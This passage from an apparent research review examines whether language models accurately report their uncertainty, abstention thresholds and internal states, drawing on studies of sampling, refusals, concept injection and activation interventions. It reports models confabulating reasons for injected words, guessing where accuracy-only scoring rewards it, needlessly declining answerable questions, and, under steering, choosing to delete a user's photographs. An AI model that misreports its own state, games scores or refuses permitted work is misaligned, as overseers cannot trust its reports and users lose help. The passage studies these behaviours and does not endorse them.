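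The failure of direct requests does not show that the information is absent from the model. The probes of Ghosh and colleagues could predict from activations whether sampled answers would disagree. Predicting disagreement is easier than predicting the answers themselves, but the result shows that the activations contain at least part of the information missing from these summaries.

### Invented options and missing ones

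To see what went wrong, Kirchhof and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-72B's samples with the summaries it wrote after reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified each set of samples and each summary as containing one answer or several. The percentages are shares of all questions.

| | Summary gives one answer | Summary gives several |
|---|---|---|
| Samples agree | 18% | 36% |
| Samples differ | 7% | 39% |

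The more common error was to suggest alternatives that the model would rarely or never give. This happened on 36% of all questions, or two thirds of the 54% on which the samples agreed. For example, in all ten samples shown, the model gave 1988 as the year of Tatsuo Miyajima's first solo exhibition, but its summary also listed 1986 as possible. The opposite error, reporting only one answer when the model gave several, occurred on 7% of all questions, or about 15% of the 46% on which the samples differed.

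Kirchhof and colleagues found that summaries listed several options on 85% of the questions where the samples differed and 67% of those where they agreed. Seeing several options in a summary is therefore very weak evidence that the samples differed, though the paper slightly overstates the result in concluding that the two are nearly independent.

The 36% may also be too high, because the classification was stricter for summaries than for samples. Under its instructions, Gemini counted samples as agreeing even if one or two differed from the majority, but counted a summary as giving several answers if it mentioned just one less likely option. A summary that correctly mentioned a rare alternative could therefore count as an error. Some rare alternatives also never appear in the samples, since an answer with a 2% chance is absent from 50 samples more than a third of the time.

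On the other hand, the 39% includes summaries that are wrong about the alternatives. When the model was asked for the founding date of Valdivia, a town in Colombia, its summary suggested 16 July or 15 August 1679. The ten samples shown gave dates from 1616 to 1886, none of them in 1679. This still counts as a match in the table because both the samples and the summary contained several answers.

An unfaithful list of possible answers can still help someone find the correct one. Qwen2.5-72B's reasoned summaries described the model less faithfully than its greedy answers did, but they included the correct answer slightly more often. According to a language model that checked the replies, the correct answer appeared in 71.3% of the greedy answers, 74.1% of the reasoned summaries and 76.0% of the summaries of samples. Longer lists have more chances to include the correct answer, and this measure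 doesn't penalise wrong ones.

### Training models to give several answers

Kirchhof and colleagues also tried to teach a model to write the summaries without samples. They trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 summaries based on samples, using questions from one dataset at a time. After 20 passes through the examples from Natural Questions, the score on the training questions improved from 93 to 87 (lower is better). It barely changed on new questions from the same dataset (94 to 93) and got worse on another dataset (95 to 98). A second training method, which rewarded the summaries over greedy answers, didn't help either. The model seems to have memorised individual summaries rather than learned to describe its own answers.

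Eikema and colleagues had more success training models to add a matching hedge, and in one of their models most of the gain carried over to new questions. Hedging may be easier to learn because it requires only an estimate of how much the answers vary, which a model might infer from how obscure the question is, while a summary also has to name the alternative answers.

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers in one reply, each with a confidence. They extended the Brier-based reward that members of the same team had developed for single answers:

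reward = number of correct answers − average of (confidence − correct)²

As before, "correct" is 1 or 0 for each answer. Suppose a model gives City A 50%, City B 30% and City C 10%, and B is correct. The reward is 1 − (0.25 + 0.49 + 0.01) ÷ 3 = 0.75. If the model had named City D instead of B, all three answers would have been wrong and the reward would have been −0.12. The model therefore does best by listing the three answers most likely to be correct, each with its true probability of being correct.

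They tested the method on medical cases with several plausible diagnoses, factual questions with some of the evidence removed, and short programming tasks. For comparison, they took three separate samples from a model trained with the single-answer version of the reward.

| Task and method | Correct answers per set of three | Accuracy of one answer | ECE of that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, three samples | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 |
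| Diagnosis, one list | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 |
| Missing evidence, three samples | 0.22 | 17% | 0.13 |
| Missing evidence, one list | 0.27 | 19% | 0.31 |
| Programming, three samples | 0.89 | 27% | 0.53 |
| Programming, one list | 1.38 | 48% | 0.37 |

For the lists, the last two columns refer to the first answer. The lists contained more correct answers on all three tasks. They also used less than half as many tokens as three separate replies, because the model didn't repeat its reasoning. Prompting the single-answer model to write a list worked less well on diagnoses, with 0.49 correct answers per set. But the first diagnosis on a trained list was less accurate than a single answer, which matters if the user will act on only one diagnosis.

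Calibration was excellent for diagnoses and poor elsewhere. On the questions with missing evidence, Puri and colleagues found that the model's three confidences tended to add up to 100%, although the correct answer was on the list less than 30% of the time. This can't have happened on every question, because the total confidence had an ECE of 0.44, which implies that the three confidences added up to at most about 71% on average. That is still far too high, and training didn't correct it even though the reward favours a lower total.

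This reward, like the single-answer reward, depends on correct answers. The tests do too, so they don't establish whether the lists match the model's answer distribution. A correct answer earns a reward even if the model would never give it when sampled, but it would count as an invented option under SelfReflect. Testing whether this training also makes lists more faithful would require sampling single answers from the trained model and comparing them with its lists. Puri and colleagues don't report such a test. They mention concurrent work by Wang and colleagues (2025) that also trains models to write out probabilities for several answers, with more emphasis on calibration.

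Another way to close the gap is to train a model's samples to follow a distribution stated in words. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports training 12 models this way, using prompts that asked for random draws from mathematical distributions. Their samples became more accurate for new kinds of distribution and for tasks in ordinary language. But the prompt supplies the distribution in these tasks, whereas a model describing its own alternatives must first find out what they are. For the models that Kirchhof and colleagues tested, the only reliable way to do that was to sample answers. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, so the result may not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

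## A model declines to answer

A model can output "I don't know" instead of an answer when its confidence is too low. This is also a report on the withheld answer, since it implies that the model's confidence was below some threshold. The threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be.

### When declining pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a scoring rule with an explicit threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right therefore has an expected score of

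p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t) = (p − t) ÷ (1 − t)

This is better than the 0 points for declining only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points. An answer with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 on average, so the model should decline. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it should answer. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 belongs to a threshold of two thirds.)

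The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), describes the same incentive differently. A correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake earns 0, and declining earns t. If t is 0.75, an answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.70 points on average, slightly less than declining.

In the treaty example, the target model names City A in 60% of its samples. If it used that rate as its probability of being right, it should answer at a threshold of 0.5 and decline at 0.75. City A is wrong, so at 0.5 the model would lose a point even though it followed the rule.

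### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests of language models count only correct answers, which is equivalent to setting a confidence threshold of 0. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than declining. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores 0. Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, allows partial credit, but under its grading guide "I don't know" may still rank below a passable answer that contains invented facts.

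Judging models only by accuracy can put a less reliable model ahead. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini declines often and makes far fewer mistakes, yet Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy. They also tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, in which each model answered twice and declined if it judged its two answers inconsistent. All four models made fewer mistakes, but they also withheld some correct answers, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject the safeguard.

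The arithmetic proves that guessing raises accuracy scores, but not that the scores cause models to guess. Kalai and colleagues infer the second claim from the way developers use the scores to choose data, training methods and models. Damani and colleagues' small-scale experiment offers some direct support for it, since training their model on correctness alone left its stated confidence useless.

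Some false answers originate earlier, when a base model is trained to predict text. Suppose that 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind would be new to the model. A calibrated base model produces birthdays about as often as its training text does, so it has to invent dates for people whose birthdays it hasn't seen, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this for facts that follow no pattern, even when the training text contains no errors. The result applies only to models that imitate their training text well. A program could avoid inventing birthdays by looking them up in a database and replying "I don't know" when one is missing.

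### Telling useful refusals from needless ones

To judge whether a model declines the right questions, one needs to know what it would have said, as well as its accuracy on the questions it answers and its coverage, the share of questions it answers. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) ask the model for a best guess after every refusal. This reveals two kinds of error: declining a question when the guess is correct, and giving a false answer instead of declining.

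Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right if it had to answer them all. It declines 30, of which it would have got 24 wrong and six right. Coverage is 70%, and accuracy on the answered questions is 54 ÷ 70, or 77%. The model wrongly declined 10% of the questions it could have got right (six of 60) and wrongly answered 40% of those it couldn't (16 of 40). Zong and colleagues combine the two rates in one score:

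J = 1 − share wrongly declined − share wrongly answered

Here J is 0.5. Perfect selection scores 1, while declining 30 questions at random scores 0 on average and leaves accuracy at 60%. The measure assumes that the forced guess is the answer the model would have given if it hadn't declined, which may not be true if declining first changes the guess.

An older approach uses questions that have no answer, so that declining is always correct. Kirichenko and colleagues' *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that reasoning models fail on such questions. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks about concepts that don't exist and reports that models treat them much like rare real ones. These tests catch invented answers, but a model that declined every question would pass them, so they have to be combined with questions the model can answer.

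On answerable questions, recent models still give wrong answers and decline questions they could get right. On PopQA, Zong and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini, with no special instructions, answered 97% of the questions and got 53% of those wrong. When told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered 29% of the questions and the share of wrong answers fell to 22%, but it declined 53% of the questions it could have got right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, given the same instruction, wrongly declined only 16% but wrongly answered 53%. Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions.

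### Whether confidence causes refusals

The same instruction had very different effects on these three models. A model might decline because its confidence in the answer is low, or because it has learned that certain kinds of question call for "I don't know". Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested these explanations in four phases. They used 1,000 SimpleQA questions, each with four answer options, and four models: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They left out a fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, because it declined only 4% of the time.

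In phase 1, the models had to answer, so neither of the two confidence measures could reflect a decision to abstain. The first, which the researchers call calibrated confidence, is the probability of the chosen option, rescaled on separate questions to match accuracy. For the second, they showed the model its answer in a separate prompt and asked it to state its confidence as one of ten classes. GPT-4o got 63.7% right, and its calibrated confidence separated right from wrong answers well, with an AUROC of 0.90.

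Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its calibrated confidence from phase 1 predicted which ones. Confidence had about ten times the effect of question difficulty, the availability of relevant text, or the question's wording and topic. A rise of ten percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

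GPT-4o's refusals depended only loosely on its confidence, though. Confidence alone gave a pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 1 is a perfect fit. Compared with phase 1, GPT-4o gave 63% fewer wrong answers but also 53% fewer right ones, and accuracy on answered questions rose only to 69.1%. Given the AUROC of 0.90, answering the questions with the highest confidence should have done much better.

In phase 3, the researchers intervened on the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They took 25 trials in which the best answer was far more probable than abstaining and 25 in which the margin was small, all with correct answers. They used the difference between the two sets' average activations as a steering vector. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of 500 new questions. Strong steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and strong steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The effect was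 greatest in the middle layers.

This is strong evidence that the steered state controls abstention, but weaker evidence that the state is confidence. The vector came from trials sorted partly by the probability of abstaining, so it may include a general willingness to answer. Kumaran and colleagues took it from phase 2 to match the situation in which they applied it. A vector from phase 1, where Gemma couldn't abstain, would better distinguish confidence from willingness to answer.

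They also estimate that 67% of the effect came from probability moving from the abstention option to the answers, and 26% from a change in the decision rule. The larger figure follows almost by definition, because Gemma always gave the most probable option and so had to answer once enough probability moved away from the abstention option.

Phase 4 gave the models explicit thresholds from 0% to 100%. They were to estimate their chance of being right without writing it down, then answer only if it exceeded the threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and confidence and threshold had about equal influence. But it was far too cautious. Leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty, the fitted model puts GPT-4o's point of indifference at

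threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both in percent. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o was therefore as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was only 46%. Solving for confidence instead, a stated threshold of 10% worked like a requirement of about 60%, and a stated threshold of 80% like one of about 99%. The instruction moved the bar in the right direction, but only about half as far as it should have.

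The original wording of the instruction had little effect on Gemma. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and kept one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. This result therefore shows that some wording can make Gemma respond to a threshold, but not that it usually does.

### Two measures of confidence, each with its own influence

Stated confidence from phase 1 separated right from wrong answers less well than calibrated confidence did. Yet in all four models, each measure predicted abstention even after controlling for the other, both when the models were free to decide whether to answer and when they were given a threshold. The two measures were only moderately correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4.

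Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a model evaluates its answer as well as generating it, and that both processes affect the decision. Statistics alone can't establish this, because two noisy measurements of a single quantity would also each improve the prediction. Probes on Gemma's activations just before the answer make the suggestion more plausible, because they explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence, including 27 percentage points that calibrated confidence didn't explain. At least some of the difference between stated and calibrated confidence is therefore present in the model's state, not just noise from the second prompt.

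The same activations predicted poorly whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.59, and any information they contained about correctness beyond the two confidence measures didn't help predict abstention. This fits Kumaran's other finding that reported confidence tracks a model's commitment to its answer more closely than it tracks whether the answer is correct. A refusal can be a faithful report of low confidence even when the answer the model withheld was correct.

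### Whether models follow a stated threshold

If models decline when their confidence is low, telling them what confidence threshold to use should control when they decline. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on four small open models (OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B), each saved at three stages of training, for 12 versions in all. The models answered short factual questions in their own words. The prompt gave Kalai and colleagues' rule, under which declining earns t. In half the conditions, Moon added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain".

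| Average share of questions declined | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding the line greatly increased how often the models declined, while changing the threshold had almost no effect. Without the line, a stricter threshold made the models decline slightly less often. The rates in the bottom row are close to 100%, which may hide some of the threshold's effect. But four other models whose rates had more room to rise, including Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, declined at most 3.4 percentage points more when the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9.

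Moon also checked individual questions. If a model declines a question at one threshold, it should decline it at every higher one, whatever probability it assigns to its answer. Without the added line, the 12 versions broke this rule on 1.4% to 40.1% of questions. With the line, they mostly followed it, because they declined nearly everything at every threshold. A model would be complying if it actually assigned almost all its answers a probability below 0.5. Those probabilities would be badly calibrated, though. An estimate based on the models' own judgements of their answers, rescaled on questions with known answers, put 46% of the answers above the 0.5 threshold, and 71% of those were right.

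To test whether models struggled to estimate the probability or to apply the threshold, Moon gave them the probability. Each prompt included the model's own answer, the chance that it was correct (70%, for instance), and the rule. The model then had to choose whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means switching between answering and abstaining exactly where the rule requires, the average score was 0.037. It rose to 0.182 when the prompt left out the question and answer. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 relied partly on their own assessment of the answer instead of the given probability, so the test doesn't isolate how well those two models apply the threshold.

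Some larger models could apply a threshold to a number they were given. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, though on only 20 questions. But both models barely changed how often they declined when they had to judge their own answers, so this ability isn't enough.

Training helped only partly. Moon trained OLMo 3 to decline when its rescaled self-judgement fell below a threshold given in the prompt, either 0.5 or 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold it hadn't seen in training. After training on four thresholds, it answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But when Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words, the model answered 93% at 0.75. The request for brevity is unlikely to have made the model so much more confident, so its refusals can't be reliable reports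 of low confidence.

The alternative is to apply the threshold outside the model, by showing an answer only if its rescaled probability is high enough. Because software enforces the threshold, coverage falls as the threshold rises. In Moon's tests, this clearly scored better than the added line at a threshold of 0.5, but not at 0.75. When Moon fitted the rescaling on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, whose questions are more obscure, the result at 0.75 was worse than declining every question. How well an external threshold selects answers still depends on calibration for the questions being asked.

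### Payoffs in the prompt

I-CALM, the method that Zong and colleagues propose, also puts the scoring rule in the prompt, along with a request for stated confidence and five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake costs 1 and declining earns 0.4. With a payoff of a for a correct answer, a penalty of b for a mistake and a reward of c for declining, answering pays if

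p > (b + c) ÷ (a + b)

which here is 1.4 ÷ 2 = 0.7. The prompt therefore sets a threshold of 70% without stating it.

For comparison, Zong and colleagues applied a cut-off to stated confidence outside the model, chosen to give the same coverage. The results on PopQA were:

| Model and method | Coverage | Wrongly answered | Wrongly declined | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, cut-off | 56% | 34.0% | 17.8% | 0.48 |
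| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 56% | 36.4% | 19.2% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, cut-off | 71% | 52.4% | 14.8% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, I-CALM | 71% | 49.9% | 12.1% | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B, cut-off | 45% | 36.4% | 36.1% | 0.28 |
| Llama 3 8B, I-CALM | 45% | 31.5% | 19.5% | 0.49 |

Zong and colleagues report an average improvement in J of 28.7%, the mean of three relative changes. Almost all of it comes from Llama's 78% gain. GPT-5 mini did slightly worse with the prompt than with the cut-off. The prompt seems mainly to change how often that model declines, not how well it chooses when to decline.

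Each part of the prompt affected GPT-5 mini's behaviour. Removing the payoffs raised coverage from 56% to 76% and lowered J to 0.33. Removing the request for a stated confidence lowered coverage to 25% and J to 0.30. Having to give a number therefore seems to keep the model from declining too readily. Removing the principles raised coverage to 68% and lowered J to 0.38.

More extreme payoffs show that GPT-5 mini is far from calculating expected scores. When Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a mistake from 1 to 100, the confidence needed to justify answering rose from 70% to over 99%. The model should have declined nearly everything, but the share of wrong answers among those it gave stayed at about 42%. When declining earned 40 points and a correct answer earned only 1, it should have declined every question. It declined more often in response, but still answered 68% of the questions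 it could get right.

### What would reconcile the findings

A model could use its confidence to decide whether to answer without following the threshold stated in the prompt. It could decline whenever its confidence falls below its own threshold, which shifts with the prompt's wording but changes little with the number in the prompt. Kumaran and colleagues would then find that confidence predicts and changes abstention, and Moon would find that the stated threshold doesn't.

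Moon's results give some support to this. With the added line, the models answered only 7% to 9% of questions, but they were right on more than 80% of these, compared with 35% to 61% when they had to answer everything. This suggests they were selective, even though they did not follow the threshold. Choosing the same share of questions by the models' own judgement of their answers did not clearly improve accuracy, so the refusals probably drew on similar information. Stated confidence was only weakly related to the decisions to answer or refuse, but it was close to its maximum on most questions, so it could not have predicted much.

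The explanation is incomplete, because GPT-4o did change how confident it had to be before answering when the threshold changed. It is probably much larger than Moon's main models, and its format was easier, with abstention as one of five numbered options and instructions to first estimate its chance of being right. Kumaran and colleagues also varied the threshold from 0% to 100%, while Moon's comparison ran from 50% to 90%. Any of these differences could explain why the results differ.

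One experiment could distinguish models that apply their own confidence threshold from models that follow the one stated in the prompt. It would give small and large models the same questions, both with numbered options and in free form, and measure their confidence before giving them the option to abstain. It would then vary the stated threshold over its full range, with and without a line naming the abstention reply, and steer the models with a vector made before abstention was an option. If models have their own threshold, steering should change which questions they decline in every format, and the added line should shift the confidence at which they start to answer. If they follow the stated threshold, this confidence should also rise point for point with it, however the threshold is worded.

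## A model is asked whether its own activations were changed

Researchers who study refusals have to estimate a model's confidence before they can test whether it caused the refusal. When researchers instead change an activation themselves, they know what changed and can check the model's report against it. They make the change in some trials but not others, and ask the same question each time. The unchanged trials, called shams, show how often the model reports a change that didn't happen.

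### Adding a concept

The best-known version of this test is concept injection, which Lindsey (2026) used on Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) is a shorter account of the same study. To get a vector for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activation for other words. In the test prompt, Lindsey told the model that the experimenter might inject a thought, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. Lindsey added the vector at one layer while the model read the question and wrote its reply.

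A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the detection before mentioning the word. The order matters because the vector also steers the text, so a model that had already written about the concept could work out the answer from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. It never reported an injected thought in 100 sham trials. This is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, so false alarms can't explain the 20%.

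The model still failed in most trials. At low strengths it usually did not detect the injection, and at high strengths its text became incoherent. After one injection of "ocean", it denied detecting a thought and then wrote that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". Some Claude versions trained to avoid refusals had many false alarms, and no base model named the concepts more often than it raised false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports moderate detection rates with no false alarms in open models, and likewise finds that the ability comes from training after the initial text-prediction stage.

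An injected vector might make a model more inclined to say yes to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors during unrelated questions that Opus 4.1 normally answered with no, and found no increase in yes answers. However, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) applies a similar control to Llama-3.1-8B, with questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese, and concludes that the yes-or-no detection test is confounded in small models. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) avoids the problem by injecting a vector at one of ten labelled positions and having the model name the position or answer "none", because a general push towards "yes" doesn't help it pick the right label.

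Lindsey finds the naming unsurprising, since the vector already pushes the model to talk about the concept. Noticing the injection is harder to explain, because the model has to register that something in its state doesn't fit the context. Noticing can also happen without consistent naming. Random vectors worked only at greater strength, and the model noticed them in nine of 100 trials, but the words it gave for them followed no apparent pattern. The experiment also can't confirm a model's claim that a thought felt "overly intense".

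Lindsey requires an introspective report to meet four conditions. It must be accurate and depend causally on the state it describes. The state's influence on the report must not pass through text the model has already written. Finally, the model must represent the state as its own before reporting it, rather than just producing a word that the state makes likely. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that this last condition is met.

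In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally said the word was an accident. When Lindsey had injected the matching concept before the word, the model more often said it had meant the word, and it made up a reason for having thought of it. Injecting the concept after the word did not have this effect, so the claim of intention depended on an earlier activation, even though the explanation was false.

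### Comparing a change with a sham

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, ran a stricter test on eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Each model was given questions from 12 standard benchmarks, then asked whether its computation had been changed, how confident it was, and where and how the change was made. The interventions zeroed ("masked") part of the computation, scaled it, added noise or replaced it with another activation. Ferrara mainly altered activations at layer 16. In three models, he also altered attention heads, which carry information between token positions, and sparse autoencoder features. Some trials also masked the context by asking about the change without showing the task or the model's answer, so neither could serve as a clue.

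Ferrara compared the reports with three controls. The first was a set of sham trials, which left the activations unchanged and measured false alarms. The second was a random change to the activations, which tested whether a model detected the particular intervention or just any disturbance. Ideally the random change would disrupt the model's predictions as much as the intervention did, but it did so only for Qwen2.5-7B. For Mistral 7B, it was about 40% more disruptive, and for the other models it matched the intervention only in size. The third control was an unaltered copy of the model, which answered from the visible text alone.

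For a yes-or-no report, the AUROC for telling interventions from shams is

AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share of "changed" under intervention − share of "changed" under sham)

Mistral reported a change in 94.9% of the usable intervention trials and 89.5% of the usable sham trials, a balanced accuracy of 0.527. A model that always or never reported a change would score 0.5.

| Model | Complete pairs | AUROC | Unusable replies |
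|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 10 | 0.500 | 83–88% |
| Mistral 7B | 74 | 0.527 | 19–30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94 | 0.500 | 0–2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 0.482 | 29–53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 88 | 0.511 | 5–8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 86 | 0.500 | 4–8% |
| Phi-4 | 88 | 0.489 | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 12 | 0.417 | 79–88% |

A pair is complete if both the intervention and its sham produced a usable reply. None of the models clearly beat chance. In larger samples, Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.5005 and Mistral had 0.5011. Across the two models' 11,216 pairs, Ferrara could rule out an advantage over chance of more than 0.0015. This bound doesn't apply to the other six models, two of which produced very few complete pairs.

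The activations contained the information that the models failed to report. Probes distinguished interventions from shams with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral, and made no errors on the 48 test activations taken at later layers. Ferrara also trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to report such changes, and it was right in all 100 intervention trials and all 100 shams, using directions it hadn't seen in training. The test can therefore register a correct report when a model gives one. But the ordinary model may have had no way to put the signal into words until it was trained to.

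The results for random changes complicate the conclusion that models can't tell when something has changed. GLM-4-9B reported a change in 7% of intervention trials and 5% of shams, but in 38% of trials with a random change, where "yes" was also the correct answer. The rates for random changes and shams correspond to an AUROC of about 0.67. Ferrara reasonably interprets such results as a response to disturbance and not to the targeted object, but GLM still detected random changes better than chance. The random changes might also have made it more inclined to say yes to any question, which control questions with an obvious "no" answer could test.

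### Lower confidence in the same answer

Confidence looks more informative than the yes-or-no reports. In two of the eight models, confidence predicted whether the report was correct better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.647 for Qwen2.5-7B (95% interval 0.577 to 0.719) and 0.587 for GLM-4-9B (0.522 to 0.651). Ferrara did not correct for selecting the two largest of eight estimates, so the evidence for GLM is weak.

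In all 190 usable trials, Qwen said that nothing had changed, so it was right in all 96 shams and wrong in all 94 intervention trials. Predicting whether its report was correct is therefore the same as predicting whether Ferrara had intervened. The AUROC of 0.647 measures how well Qwen's confidence separates the two conditions, and is not further evidence that Qwen could tell its right reports from its wrong ones.

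Average confidence was 0.858 in shams and 0.620 under intervention, so some information about the change reached the model's output. But an intervention might lower the model's confidence in any statement, even an unrelated one such as "Paris is in France", without the model detecting a change. Ferrara doesn't report Qwen's confidence under random changes or in unrelated statements, which would help distinguish this effect from detection. The 24-point gap is also large for an AUROC of only 0.647, which suggests that a minority of very low values pulled down the average.

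Qwen's confidence was not well calibrated either. It averaged about 74% across all trials, but barely half of the reports were right. An overseer could use a fall in confidence as a warning after comparing it with sham trials, but a single reply of "no change, 62% sure" would be misleading.

### A state the model has words for

The negative results might reflect the kind of change Ferrara made. A model can say "dust" when someone injects the concept of dust, but it has no obvious word for a zeroed activation. In a follow-up, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), Ferrara therefore added a direction for pain, sadness or fear while a model worked on a neutral task. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found the pain direction by contrasting descriptions of pain with descriptions of other emotions and sensations.

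The model then had to say what had changed, in two versions of the same conversation. In one, Ferrara applied the direction again over the task and answer. In the other, no direction was added. The text was identical, so any difference between the reports had to come from the internal state. In 106 of 108 combinations of emotion, model, wording and strength, there was no trial in which the model named the emotion correctly with the direction added but not without it. The other two combinations each had one such trial out of 120. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, didn't name pain in any of 2,880 trials.

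"Pain" may not be the best name for what the direction does. In open-ended replies, it led models to write words like "guilty" and "worthless", but never words for physical pain. A wrong label can't explain the whole result, because the models could also have reported only that something had changed, and Qwen2.5-32B never did this without added training.

Leaving the direction on while the model answered made little difference at about the strength Tagliabue and colleagues used, with at most 1.9% of reports naming pain. Results for sadness and fear varied more. In six of 20 comparisons, models named these emotions 2 to 30 percentage points more often when describing themselves than when judging a neutral passage under the same steering.

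Probes could tell pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, and the pain direction also affected what the model did. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain direction and 16% to 29% with the sadness direction. The state was therefore missing from the model's report even though it affected the model's choice. Sarfati and colleagues lacked this evidence of failed self-report for their forecaster.

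A model might report more under other prompts. *Latent Introspection* reports that adding accurate information about introspection mechanisms to the prompt raised a model's sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only a 0.6% increase in false positives. Ferrara tried several ways of asking about pain without success, but no set of failed prompts can rule out that another would work.

### Choices first, accurate descriptions later

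Injected states are unlike anything a model encounters in training. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, instead trained models to have particular preferences and asked for a description of them. The models, from the Qwen3 family, made choices on behalf of characters such as Gregor Samsa, who might be choosing between two washing machines. Each character had a random preference weight pᵢ, from −100 to 100, for each of five attributes, and the better option was the one with the higher utility:

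U = Σ pᵢ × (valueᵢ − minimumᵢ) ÷ (maximumᵢ − minimumᵢ)

Suppose Samsa's weights are −100 for noise and +50 for price, and the options match on everything else. Machine A is at 20% of the noise range and 40% of the price range, so it scores −20 + 20 = 0. Machine B is at 60% and 80%, so it scores −60 + 40 = −20, and Samsa should choose A. Common sense wouldn't suggest that he likes high prices. Training showed the model only the right choices, not the weights.

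In separate conversations, Atkinson and colleagues asked the model to state the weights. They also inferred the weights it actually used from its choices. They call the correlation between stated and actual weights "faithfulness", and they use "grounding" for what this report calls causal faithfulness.

Qwen3-32B's choices became accurate well before its descriptions of them did. After 1,000 training steps, the weights behind its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but its stated weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights behind its choices. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The descriptions improved even though the model was not trained to describe its choices.

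Not all models followed this order. The smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose well but not to describe the preferences, and the 4B and 8B models' descriptions correlated negatively with their choices. In Gemma 4 31B, either choices and descriptions improved together or the descriptions stayed poor. When Qwen3-32B could reason in text before reporting, its descriptions were fairly faithful throughout training. At 1,000 steps, it may have had the information but been unable to use it in an immediate answer. Alternatively, it could have imagined some choices while reasoning and inferred the weights from them.

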